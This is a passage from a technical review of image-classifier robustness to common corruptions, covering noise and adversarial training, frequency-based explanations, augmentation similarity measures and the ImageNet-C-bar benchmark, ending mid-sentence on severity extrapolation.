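Rusak and colleagues measured noise tolerance by drawing a noise pattern for each test image and scaling it up until the classifier made a mistake. The original network failed at a median noise size of 39.1 for uniform noise, or about 0.10 per colour value, and 15.7 for noise from a generator trained against that network. Gaussian training raised these medians to 74.9 and 31.8, and adversarial noise training raised them to 137.0 and 95.4, even though the test used newly trained generators.

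The large gain in noise tolerance from adversarial noise training carried over only slightly to other corruptions. On the twelve non-noise corruptions, adversarial noise training scored 47.7%, 0.6 points more than training on plain Gaussian noise. A variant whose generator could produce blotches three pixels across did better on snow (39% against 36%) but slightly worse on average (47.0%).

### What differed from the 2018 experiment

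The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on noise differed from the successful ones in several ways at once.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | network already trained on ImageNet |
| Clean photographs | none, or half in one mixed network | half of every batch |
| Images under the noise | greyscale at 30% contrast | colour at full contrast |
| Noise strength | random, from the test levels | one fixed, tuned value |
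| Categories | 16 | 1,000 |

Starting from a trained network helps but is not essential. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from random weights for 120 epochs, though they give no figures. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained all their noise networks from random weights and still found that the benefits carried over to other corruptions.

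Kireev and colleagues also tested the effect of clean images by comparing training with noise on every image to training with noise on half of them, tuning the noise strength separately for each. Averaging their CIFAR-10-C accuracy over the twelve corruptions that are not noise gives 80.1% for ordinary training, 79.4% with noise on every image and 83.9% with noise on half.

Kireev and colleagues attribute this to what they call σ-overfitting. Noise spread over thousands of pixel values has nearly the same total size every time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.05 has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 2.77, which rarely varies by more than a few percent. Training only on such images does not ensure that a network performs well under smaller changes. They found that the loss of such a network was lowest for noise close to the trained strength and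 rose for both weaker and stronger noise.

The same effect may explain an odd result from Rusak and colleagues. Their network trained at σ = 0.5 typically began to fail when the noise reached only about 0.19 per colour value, whereas the one trained on five weaker noise levels withstood about 0.34. Mixing in clean images evidently reduces σ-overfitting but doesn't remove it.

But a shortage of clean images can't fully explain the 2018 failure. Noise strength in that experiment already varied from image to image, and the network trained half on colour photographs failed too.

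Rusak and colleagues attribute the failure to noise strength and describe the 2018 levels as "vastly higher" than their own. In raw terms, however, the uniform noise in the main 2018 comparison (0.20) was less than half of their σ (0.5). Relative to the reduced contrast of those images, it was about 0.67, which is higher than 0.5 but not vastly so, though the 2018 training also included stronger levels. Rusak and colleagues showed that strength matters in their own design, but they did not repeat the test with low-contrast grey images.

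None of these studies varied only the number of categories. But CIFAR-10 has just ten, and adding noise to half of its training images raised accuracy on impulse noise from 51.4% to 87.3%, so having few categories evidently does not prevent transfer.

Comparing two ways of training InceptionV3, another image network, on noise helps to separate these factors. Ford and colleagues trained it from random weights, adding noise of random strength to every image. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained version, adding noise of one strength, σ = 0.4, to half the images. Accuracy on the three noise types rose by about 4 points with Ford's method and 20 with Rusak's. On the other twelve corruptions, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.0 and 4.9 points. Ford's random strengths include some very weak noise, which may serve the same purpose as the clean images in Rusak's training.

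Heavy noise on low-contrast images is therefore the most likely cause of the 2018 failure, but confirming this would require repeating the original experiment at full contrast.

### Images as sums of waves

Even the successful noise training helped far more with pixelation and glass blur than with fog. Yin and colleagues attribute such differences to the frequencies each corruption affects.

A *Fourier transform* rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes (low frequencies) represent gradual changes such as the shading of a sky, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) represent fine detail such as fur. The *frequency spectrum* gives the strength of each wave. For example, a row of pixels with values 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 is the sum of a constant 0.5 and a wave that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour, a simple blur, removes only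 the alternating wave. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 changes only the constant.

Yin and colleagues measure a corruption's spectrum by subtracting each clean image from its corrupted copy, taking the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaging the strength of each frequency over many images. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) uses squared strengths instead to study models that process images and text together. The squared strengths add up to the total squared change in the pixels, so they show how a corruption divides its energy among frequencies.

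Gaussian noise has equal average energy at every frequency. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which uses Fourier analysis to test compressed networks, classes 145 of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image as low. By that definition, about 86% of the energy of Gaussian noise is in high frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, as do the changes that fog and reduced contrast produce. Blur mainly removes high frequencies.

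These facts may explain why noise training has mixed effects. A network can resist noise by relying less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This shift also helps when blur removes fine detail, but it makes the network more vulnerable to fog, which alters broad patterns. In the previous section's two-feature illustration, fine detail would be the feature that training corrupts, and broad patterns would be the feature that gains weight.

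### Testing the frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues made *Fourier heat maps* to find out which waves a network is sensitive to. They added a single wave pattern of fixed size to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured the error rate. They repeated this for every frequency and displayed the error rates as a grid of colours, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained with noise coped much better with high frequencies and slightly worse with the very lowest. In a further test with random noise confined to a few of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

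They also trained a network with a fixed filter in front of it. If the explanation is right, a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, should reproduce the effects of noise training, and a high-pass filter should reverse them. The table gives their ImageNet accuracies in percent.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
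| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |

The results for blur, pixelation, fog and contrast fit the prediction well, but the result for noise fits less well. The low-pass filter kept a square of 45 by 45 frequencies out of 224 by 224, so it discarded about 96% of the noise energy. Yet it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by only 4 points, compared with 25 for noise training. Most of the gain from noise training must therefore come from something other than ignoring high frequencies.

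Yin and colleagues found a clearer failure when they tried the reverse approach, training a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog itself fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images carry so much of their information in low frequencies.

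Another possible reason is that an average spectrum leaves out how the waves line up with the image. Reducing contrast to a fraction c changes an image x with mean brightness m by

$$-(1-c)(x-m).$$

This change is a faded negative of the image, so each of its waves lines up with one in the image and weakens it. Random noise with the same spectrum has its waves in random positions, and training on it prepares a network for blotches rather than for a faded picture. Fog also fades the picture, so the same argument may apply, but Yin and colleagues did not test it.

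Noise training sometimes hurts accuracy on fog, but when Rusak and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits, accuracy on foggy digits rose from 50% to 91%. The digits' black background may explain the improvement. Pixel values can't go below 0, so noise with σ = 0.5 brightens black areas to about 0.2 on average, which may have acted somewhat like haze during training.

The drop in accuracy on fog also depends on the training method. On ImageNet, it was about 10 points for Yin and colleagues, who added noise to every image, and 2 points for Rusak and colleagues, who left half the images clean. The two groups used different versions of the test files, but Kireev and colleagues saw the same tendency within one experiment. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 88.5% on fog after ordinary training, 78.7% with noise on half the images and 71.5% with noise on every image.

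### Training on tiny adversarial changes

*Adversarial training* offers a second test of the frequency explanation. For each training image, the program looks for the small change that most increases the classifier's loss, and then trains the classifier on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The radius ε limits the size of the change δ. This search finds a change specific to each image, whereas the noise generator learns one distribution of noise for all images.

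Adversarial training had a poor reputation as a defence against common corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested another group's adversarially trained ResNet-50, which scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below an ordinary ResNet-50. On fog, it scored 5.8% and the ordinary model scored 45.8%. Kireev and colleagues suspected that the problem was the radius, which limits how much training can alter an image, because researchers usually choose it to resist deliberate attacks. When they limited the change to each pixel value, a standard radius of 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly worse than ordinary training, but a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%.

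Limiting the total length of the change worked slightly better. The table shows their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C for several radii of this kind.

| Test corruption | Ordinary (ε = 0) | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
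| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

At the best radius, 0.1, accuracy rose on 12 of the 15 corruptions, though the network had trained on none of them. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by less than half the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Most of the test corruptions are more than ten times as large. A network can therefore become robust to large corruptions by training on tiny changes, provided those changes are the most harmful ones.

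Accuracy on fog and contrast fell steadily as the radius grew, and even the smallest radius reduced it. Yin and colleagues had found that heat maps of an adversarially trained network and a noise-trained one showed the same low-frequency weakness. The two training methods change images in very different ways, so their shared pattern of gains and losses supports the frequency explanation.

The benefit was much smaller on larger images. On 100 ImageNet categories, the best adversarial training of this kind raised average corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Training with noise on half the images reached 55.2%, but that average includes the noise corruptions, and accuracy on clean photographs fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. Kireev and colleagues chose their radii using the test corruptions, but when they chose again using only the four extra types, they got the same radius for this kind of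 adversarial training on both datasets.

### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly confirmed the frequency explanation's predictions for blur and fog, but has weakened the explanation for noise. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) finds that L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights, makes a network rely more on low frequencies. As expected, the regularised network handled low-resolution images better than the baseline, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise. The paper suggests this is because noise also disturbs low frequencies, and a network that depends on them has no other features to use.

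*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports a similar result for a ResNet-18 trained to favour low frequencies. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise stayed at about 45%, while its accuracy on fog fell from 70.8% to 68.8%. Another network in the comparison improved on noise, from 45.1% to 62.9%, but also lost about six points on fog and four on contrast. Together with the low-pass filter experiment, these results suggest that a preference for low frequencies is a side effect of noise training and not the main reason it protects against noise. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites large-scale evaluations that contradict several other single-bias explanations of robustness, such as a preference for texture over shape.

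The effect of fog also depends on what a network learned from its training images. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks on images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue slides and fabrics, but the networks relied mostly on a few low frequencies, which reflect shading and camera effects. Even the mildest fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Some of that improvement may have come from filtering out part of the fog, but accuracy on uncorrupted images also rose, by up to 10%, so the networks had been underusing fine detail.

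## Augmentation methods tested on deliberately dissimilar corruptions

Researchers usually test a network on unseen corruptions by removing the test corruptions from the training set. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that the remaining training images can still closely resemble the test corruptions. They trained CIFAR-10 networks, each on one kind of simple transformation, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training sets contained. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better than the clean-image network. The training procedure overlaid several transformed copies of each image, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look much like motion blur.

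They then developed a measure of how similar an augmentation is to a corruption, and used the same features to build a test set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Every augmentation method they tried gained less on the new set than on ImageNet-C, but some lost far more of their advantage than others.

### Measuring how similar two transformations are

Comparing pixels would be little use, since two random draws of the same noise differ at nearly every pixel. Mintun and colleagues instead compared what transformations do to the features of a trained network. They took a 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the standard light augmentation, and used the numbers in its last hidden layer, written f̂(x), to describe an image x. The feature vector of a transformation t is the average change it causes:

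$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

D_S is a fixed random sample of 100 training images. Suppose it contained only two images, each with two features. If blurring moves the features of a dog photograph from (3, 1) to (2, 2) and those of a car photograph from (1, 4) to (0, 6), the changes are (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), so their average, f(blur), is (−1, 1.5). Two transformations are similar if their vectors are close together.

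An augmentation method draws a different transformation each time, so it corresponds to a whole cloud of such vectors. The obvious way to compare it with a corruption is to measure the distance between the centres of the two clouds:

$$d_{\text{mean}}(\text{aug}, \text{cor}) = \|\mu_{\text{aug}} - \mu_{\text{cor}}\|.$$

Here μ_aug is the average feature vector of the augmentations that the method draws, and μ_cor is the average over random draws of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues argue that this distance is the wrong one for predicting robustness, and propose the *minimal sample distance*:

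$$d_{\text{MSD}}(\text{aug}, \text{cor}) = \min_{a \in A}\|f(a) - \mu_{\text{cor}}\|.$$

A is a large sample of augmentations, 100,000 in the experiments. The formula uses only the augmentation closest to the corruption's centre.

To justify this, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between the centres grew steadily, but the test error stayed low until the share was almost zero. The minimal sample distance also stayed low for most mixtures.

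A simple example shows why the two distances behave so differently. Suppose impulse noise is at (10, 0) and motion blur is at (0, 10), ignoring the random variation within each. With 10% impulse noise, the centre of the mixture is (1, 9), which is 12.7 from impulse noise. With no impulse noise, that distance is only slightly larger, at 14.1. The minimal sample distance is 0 with 10% impulse noise and 14.1 without any, which matches the pattern in the errors. Mintun and colleagues expected this result because neural networks can often memorise rare training examples, so a few noisy images are enough.

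### A test over 512 augmentation schemes

To test whether the distance predicts robustness more generally, they started from nine simple transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour. Each subset of the nine was one augmentation scheme, making 2⁹ = 512 in all. They trained a network with each scheme and measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, none of which was among the nine transformations.

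They then computed a rank correlation for each corruption, which is 1 if the schemes closest to the corruption always have the lowest errors and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The three exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). The correlation for fog was 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but the distance did not predict the fog error of AutoAugment, a published method that the study also tested.

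Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a poor fit because it varies so much between photographs. The averaging in f(t) may make this worse. If brightening raised a feature by 2 in dark photographs and lowered it by 2 in light ones, the average change would be zero, and brightening would appear to have no effect.

This kind of correlation might arise simply because schemes with more transformations are more varied. Greater variety gives a scheme more chances of producing something close to any given corruption, and it might also improve robustness by itself. Two further results make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Adding *solarising*, which inverts the brightest pixels, to a scheme brought it much closer to impulse noise but hardly changed its distance from motion blur. Adding sideways shifts did the opposite. The second result comes from an experiment with AugMix, a widely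 used augmentation method.

### How AugMix works

AugMix starts from simple operations such as rotations, shifts and solarising. Applying many of them one after another gives varied images but, as *AugMix* (2019) points out, can quickly degrade an image beyond use. The method therefore mixes several short chains:

1. Draw a few random chains of operations, for instance a rotation followed by solarising.
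2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the image.
3. Average the copies, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the result with the original image in a random proportion.

In symbols, if c₁ to c_k are the chains, w₁ to w_k their weights and m the share of the original image, the augmented image is

$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, c_i(x).$$

AugMix also adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different predictions for different versions of an image. *Fed-AugMix* (2024), which applies the method to training spread over many devices, sets out the calculation. Let p₀ be the predicted probabilities for the original image, p₁ and p₂ those for two augmented versions, and q the average of the three. The total loss is

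$$L = \ell(p_0, y) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\text{KL}(p_0\|q) + \text{KL}(p_1\|q) + \text{KL}(p_2\|q)\big],$$

where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the categories, measures how far p is from q, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term. Suppose that a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one augmented version, but only 0.3 for the other version, with "cat" as the sole alternative. The average is 0.7 and the bracketed term, divided by three, comes to 0.19. If all three predictions agreed it would be zero, even if all three were wrong, so the network still needs the classification loss. Like a contrastive loss, this term rewards invariance directly. It compares final predictions, though, and uses no negatives.

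Mintun and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency loss when they measured its distances and in the experiment mentioned above, so those results concern only its augmented images. They don't say they left it out of the comparison of the two test sets below, so those AugMix scores may include it.

The experiment ranked 100,000 randomly drawn AugMix transformations by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Networks were then trained on a fixed number of the closest, the farthest or a random selection. Ordinary AugMix training would use about 5 million different transformations, but about 1,000 random ones did just as well, and around 100 of the closest did slightly better. Training on the closest transformations improved accuracy by about one percentage point over ordinary AugMix, while training on the farthest reduced it by about five. The selections were equal in size, so the number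 of transformations can't explain the difference. The small benefit from seeing similar transformations more often is consistent with the mixture experiment.

### Building ImageNet-C-bar

If robustness depends on similarity, a method that does well on ImageNet-C may do badly on corruptions that resemble neither ImageNet-C nor the method's own transformations. Mintun and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-C-bar, to check this.

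Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and objects that partly cover the picture. Each had ten severity levels, and people could still interpret the image at all of them. The researchers sampled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruption types at five severity levels, and kept only those on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this filter, choosing the ten corruptions farthest from ImageNet-C would have favoured the strongest distortions, which change the features most.

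For each candidate set C_new, they measured how far each corruption lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C and averaged the results:

$$d(C_{\text{new}}, C_{\text{IN-C}}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{new}}}\Big[\min_{c' \in C_{\text{IN-C}}} d_{\text{mean}}(c, c')\Big].$$

This formula uses the distance between centres because neither of the two corruptions it compares is a broad mixture. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to the distance on average, and kept the top ten. These include checkerboards that hide parts of the image, concentric waves, bright sparkles, dark "inverse sparkles", and refraction like that of rippling water. CIFAR-10-C-bar was built the same way and shares five of the ten types.

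They settled on this procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, so they did not pick corruptions to embarrass any of them.

### How much of each method's gain survived

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. The table shows how many percentage points each method took off each error, and the reduction on ImageNet-C-bar as a share of the reduction on ImageNet-C.

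| Method | What it does to training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | adds Gaussian noise to a square patch | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | repaints textures in the style of paintings | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Adversarial noise training | adds noise from a trained generator | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | combines the two methods | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
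| DeepAugment | distorts the internal features of an image-to-image network | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| AugMix | averages chains of simple operations | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AutoAugment | applies learned combinations of simple operations | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only 13%. The adversarial noise training and both DeepAugment entries come from published networks trained with other settings, so their gains over this baseline partly reflect the difference in training settings.

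The new corruptions do not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five other published networks that do not depend mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and a network trained on a very large set of weakly labelled images. Three had errors 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had errors 0.1 and 1.1 points higher.

A large part of the remaining gains comes from one corruption, "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the image much as impulse noise scatters bright ones. Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have wrongly classed it as dissimilar. AugMix cut the error on this corruption from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for almost half of the method's total gain on the new set. For adversarial noise training, the share is 86%. Without blue noise, the average gain falls to 3.0 points for AugMix,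 0.6 for adversarial noise training and 0.3 for Patch Gaussian.

The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. Patch Gaussian's gain fell from 10.0 points on CIFAR-10-C to 3.3 on the new set, and all of the remaining gain came from blue noise. Patch Gaussian raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5% on images with coloured fringes like those from a poor lens. AugMix kept 70% of its gain and AutoAugment 80%.

DeepAugment combined with AugMix, the strongest entry on ImageNet, also had very uneven results. It cut the error by 31 points on a single superimposed wave pattern and by 15 on concentric waves, but by only 2.4 on inverse sparkles. The two wave patterns and blue noise account for 85% of its gain on the new set.

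No method in the table reduced the error on inverse sparkles below 74%. Without a network trained specifically on this corruption, we can't tell whether training failed to generalise or the sparkles hide too much of the object. The two test sets are equally hard for an ordinary network because they were matched on its average error, but they may not leave equal room for improvement. The smaller gains on the dissimilar corruptions could therefore be partly because even networks trained on those corruptions would improve less.

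Similarity does not explain every result. Stylized-ImageNet looks unlike the corruptions in either set, yet its gain was two thirds smaller on the dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting textures mostly protects against changes to fine detail, which are more common in ImageNet-C.

### The case for broad augmentation

Mintun and colleagues conclude that networks do generalise between similar transformations, so one simple operation can protect against many complicated corruptions. Sideways shifts, for example, help with motion blur. Since a few similar examples are enough, a method can include a wide range of transformations without losing much on any of them. This would explain why the broader methods kept more of their gains. AugMix and DeepAugment both still clearly beat the ordinary network on the new set.

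They recommend treating corruption types like examples in any other learning problem, with separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. By that standard the field has very little data, because ImageNet-C has only 15 types and many augmentation methods combine only about ten operations. The four extra corruption types supplied with ImageNet-C are a poor tuning set because they closely resemble the main 15. This resemblance weakens the check in the previous section, where Rusak and colleagues trained on speckle noise, and the similar check by Kireev and colleagues.

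### One-way transfer between image obfuscations

People disguise forbidden images to get them past automatic content moderation filters. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, imitated such disguises with 22 transformations of ImageNet photographs, including overlaid text and icons, swirls, interleaved photographs and style transfer. Networks could train on all but three of the transformations, which were held out. They had to sort the images into the 16 everyday categories that Geirhos and colleagues used.

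Training a ResNet-50 half on clean images and half on the 19 obfuscations gave high accuracy on those 19 but limited generalisation to the three held-out ones. Larger networks did not close the gap. When Stimberg and colleagues added the training obfuscations one at a time, accuracy on the held-out ones stayed mostly flat, then jumped whenever a related obfuscation was added. We would expect this from the minimal sample distance, since an extra transformation should help only if it is closer to the test corruption than those already included.

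Some of the transfer was much stronger in one direction than the other. One obfuscation shrinks the image and pastes it onto an unrelated photograph, while another pastes it onto a blurred copy of itself. Training on the first raised accuracy on the second by more than 30 points, but training on the second raised accuracy on the first by less than 10. This may be because the blurred background still shows the object, so a network can learn to use the background to identify it. With an unrelated background, the network has to find the small picture and ignore the rest, which also works when the background is a blurred copy.

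The distance between the centres of two transformations is the same in both directions, so it can't explain such a difference. The minimal sample distance can differ by direction, but only because it compares individual samples of the augmentation with the average of the corruption. It doesn't measure which clues a network learns to use.

Stimberg and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-C. Training on the 19 obfuscations helped mainly with the noise corruptions, and more at higher severities. They suspect that training on noise would do little for obfuscations, but they did not test this. The case of the two pasted backgrounds is therefore better evidence for one-way transfer.

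Their benchmark also tests whether a training objective designed to find stable features helps with unseen transformations. They tried four algorithms for coping with distribution shift. Three of them, including *invariant risk minimisation*, used labels identifying the obfuscation applied to each training image. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the category equally well in every group of images. On the held-out obfuscations, none of the four algorithms did significantly better than ordinary training.

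### Staying close to the clean image

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a different account of why some augmentations work, arguing that it matters how close the augmented images come to the originals. They prove, under certain assumptions, that an augmentation favours *flat minima* if it covers the immediate neighbourhood of each training image. Flat minima are solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. They also derive a limit on the error after a distribution shift, and this limit tightens as the covered neighbourhood grows.

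To test the theory, they measured how often five augmentation methods produce images very close to the original. On CIFAR-100, AugMix did so most often, while DeepAugment and a style-transfer method almost never did. As predicted, AugMix halved the error on CIFAR-10-C, from 30.5% to 15.2%, and the other two gave no improvement. DeepAugment does produce such images on ImageNet, and there it cut the ImageNet-C error from 69.4% to 56.7%.

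The theory is less reliable for ranking the methods that satisfy its condition. PixMix, which mixes photographs with other patterns, produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix on CIFAR-100 but had lower errors on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment covered the neighbourhood of the clean image about equally, yet AugMix left the ImageNet-C error unchanged at 69.3%. Some coverage near the clean image may well be necessary, which would fit the benefit of leaving half of the training images free of noise, but this coverage does not determine which corruptions a method will help with.

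Gains in percentage points are a fair guide to transfer only if the starting errors on the two test sets are similar, and in Yoo and Yoon's results they were not. Their ordinary network had an error of 30.5% on CIFAR-10-C but only 8.1% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, although Mintun and colleagues had matched the two sets at an error of about 27%. AugMix reduced the error by fewer points on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C (6.4 against 15.3) but removed a larger share of the errors (79% against 50%).

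### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods have scores on both sets. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) add computer-generated images to the training set, restyle some of the images as paintings, and apply TrivialAugment, which picks simple operations at random. The table shows gains in accuracy, in percentage points, on the two corrupted versions of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet with small images.

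| Training method | ImageNet-C types | C-bar types |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| AugMix + DeepAugment | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Mixup + CutMix | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Generated images only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Full method | 24.6 | 13.7 |

The full method has the highest scores on both sets, but its gain on the second set is only 56% of its gain on the first, almost the same share as for DeepAugment with AugMix in 2021. The sets are not perfectly matched, because the starting errors were 75% on the first and 69% on the second. The gain is still smaller on the second set when measured as the share of errors removed, at 20% compared with 33% on the first. On CIFAR-10, the full method kept 79% of its gain and AugMix kept 80%.

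Siedel and colleagues also added AugMix's consistency loss, which rewards consistent predictions, to their full method. This required training on three times as many images, and it changed accuracy on the corrupted sets by +0.2 points for CIFAR-10, −0.8 for CIFAR-100 and −2.9 for TinyImageNet. The loss brought no reliable benefit when the training images were already varied.

*Suppress and Diversify*, from 2026, modifies the network's first layers instead of the training images. During the first few epochs, it compares each filter's (a small pattern detector's) output on clean images with its output on copies with two familiar changes, altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the half of the filters whose output changes least, replaces the others with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of that half, and freezes the whole set while the rest of the network trains.

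The paper reports results for 28 combinations of network and training method, using corruption error relative to AlexNet. On ImageNet-C, the method improved all 28. On ImageNet-C-bar, it improved 16, made 10 worse and left two unchanged. The average reduction was 3.3 points on ImageNet-C and 0.7 on ImageNet-C-bar, about a fifth as large. Error also rose on some corruptions within ImageNet-C. For a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, corruption error fell from 67.5 to 57.0 on Gaussian noise but rose from 48.8 to 52.5 on fog.

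The same paper's baseline scores show no such gap for some general training methods. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, Mixup reduced corruption error by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.0 on ImageNet-C-bar. The modern recipe, which combines several augmentations with much longer training, reduced it by 10.2 and 13.3 points. It also raised accuracy on clean photographs from 75.7% to 80.7%, so part of its benefit probably comes from a better classifier overall. Even AugMix reduced error slightly more on ImageNet-C-bar (4.6 points) than on ImageNet-C (a modest 3.9 points).

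Mixup and CutMix also did better on the C-bar corruptions in the tests by Siedel and colleagues. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, while CutMix pastes part of one photograph onto another. They may again have succeeded because they resemble the test corruptions, since ImageNet-C-bar contains more patterns laid over the picture. Stimberg and colleagues found that, of seven augmentation methods, Mixup was the best against overlaid icons, text and photographs, and CutMix was the best against images pasted onto a background. Only these two methods improved accuracy on all three held-out obfuscations. AugMix helped a lot with one that lowers contrast in triangular areas, but not with one that places the image in a new scene at an angle.

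The gap between ImageNet-C and the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar has not clearly narrowed since 2021. The largest gains on ImageNet-C still shrink on ImageNet-C-bar, and the methods whose gains do not shrink tend to be general ones that also improve accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on the dissimilar corruptions has risen, however. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 79.4 on ImageNet-C-bar, while ConvNeXt-base, a larger and more recent network trained with the modern recipe, has an error of 53.1 there and 53.6 on ImageNet-C.

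## The same corruption at higher severity

The accuracy of a network trained on light snow often falls steeply in heavier snow, even though the type of corruption is the same. This happens either because the heavier snow has destroyed information the network needs or because the network has failed to generalise what it learned from light snow.

### Lost information or failed extrapolation

A single-feature classifier shows how the specialist ceiling separates the two. The feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier chooses the first class whenever the feature exceeds a threshold.

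Two corruptions act on this feature. A shift, which might represent brightening, adds 1 to its value when mild and 3 when severe. Noise raises its standard deviation to 1.25 when mild and 5 when severe. One classifier is trained on the mild shift and another on the mild noise, and each is then tested on the severe version of the same corruption.

| Corruption | Learned threshold | Accuracy, mild | Accuracy, severe | Specialist, severe | Gap |
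|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1 | 84.1% | 57.9% | 84.1% | 26 points |
| Noise | 0 | 78.8% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 0 |

Both classifiers reach 57.9% accuracy. Under the severe shift, the classes average 4 and 2, so most examples of both lie above the learned threshold. A specialist recovers all the lost accuracy by moving the threshold to 3. Under severe noise, the best threshold is still 0, so no training can improve accuracy.

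In general, the fall in a model's accuracy from mild to severe is the sum of two parts:

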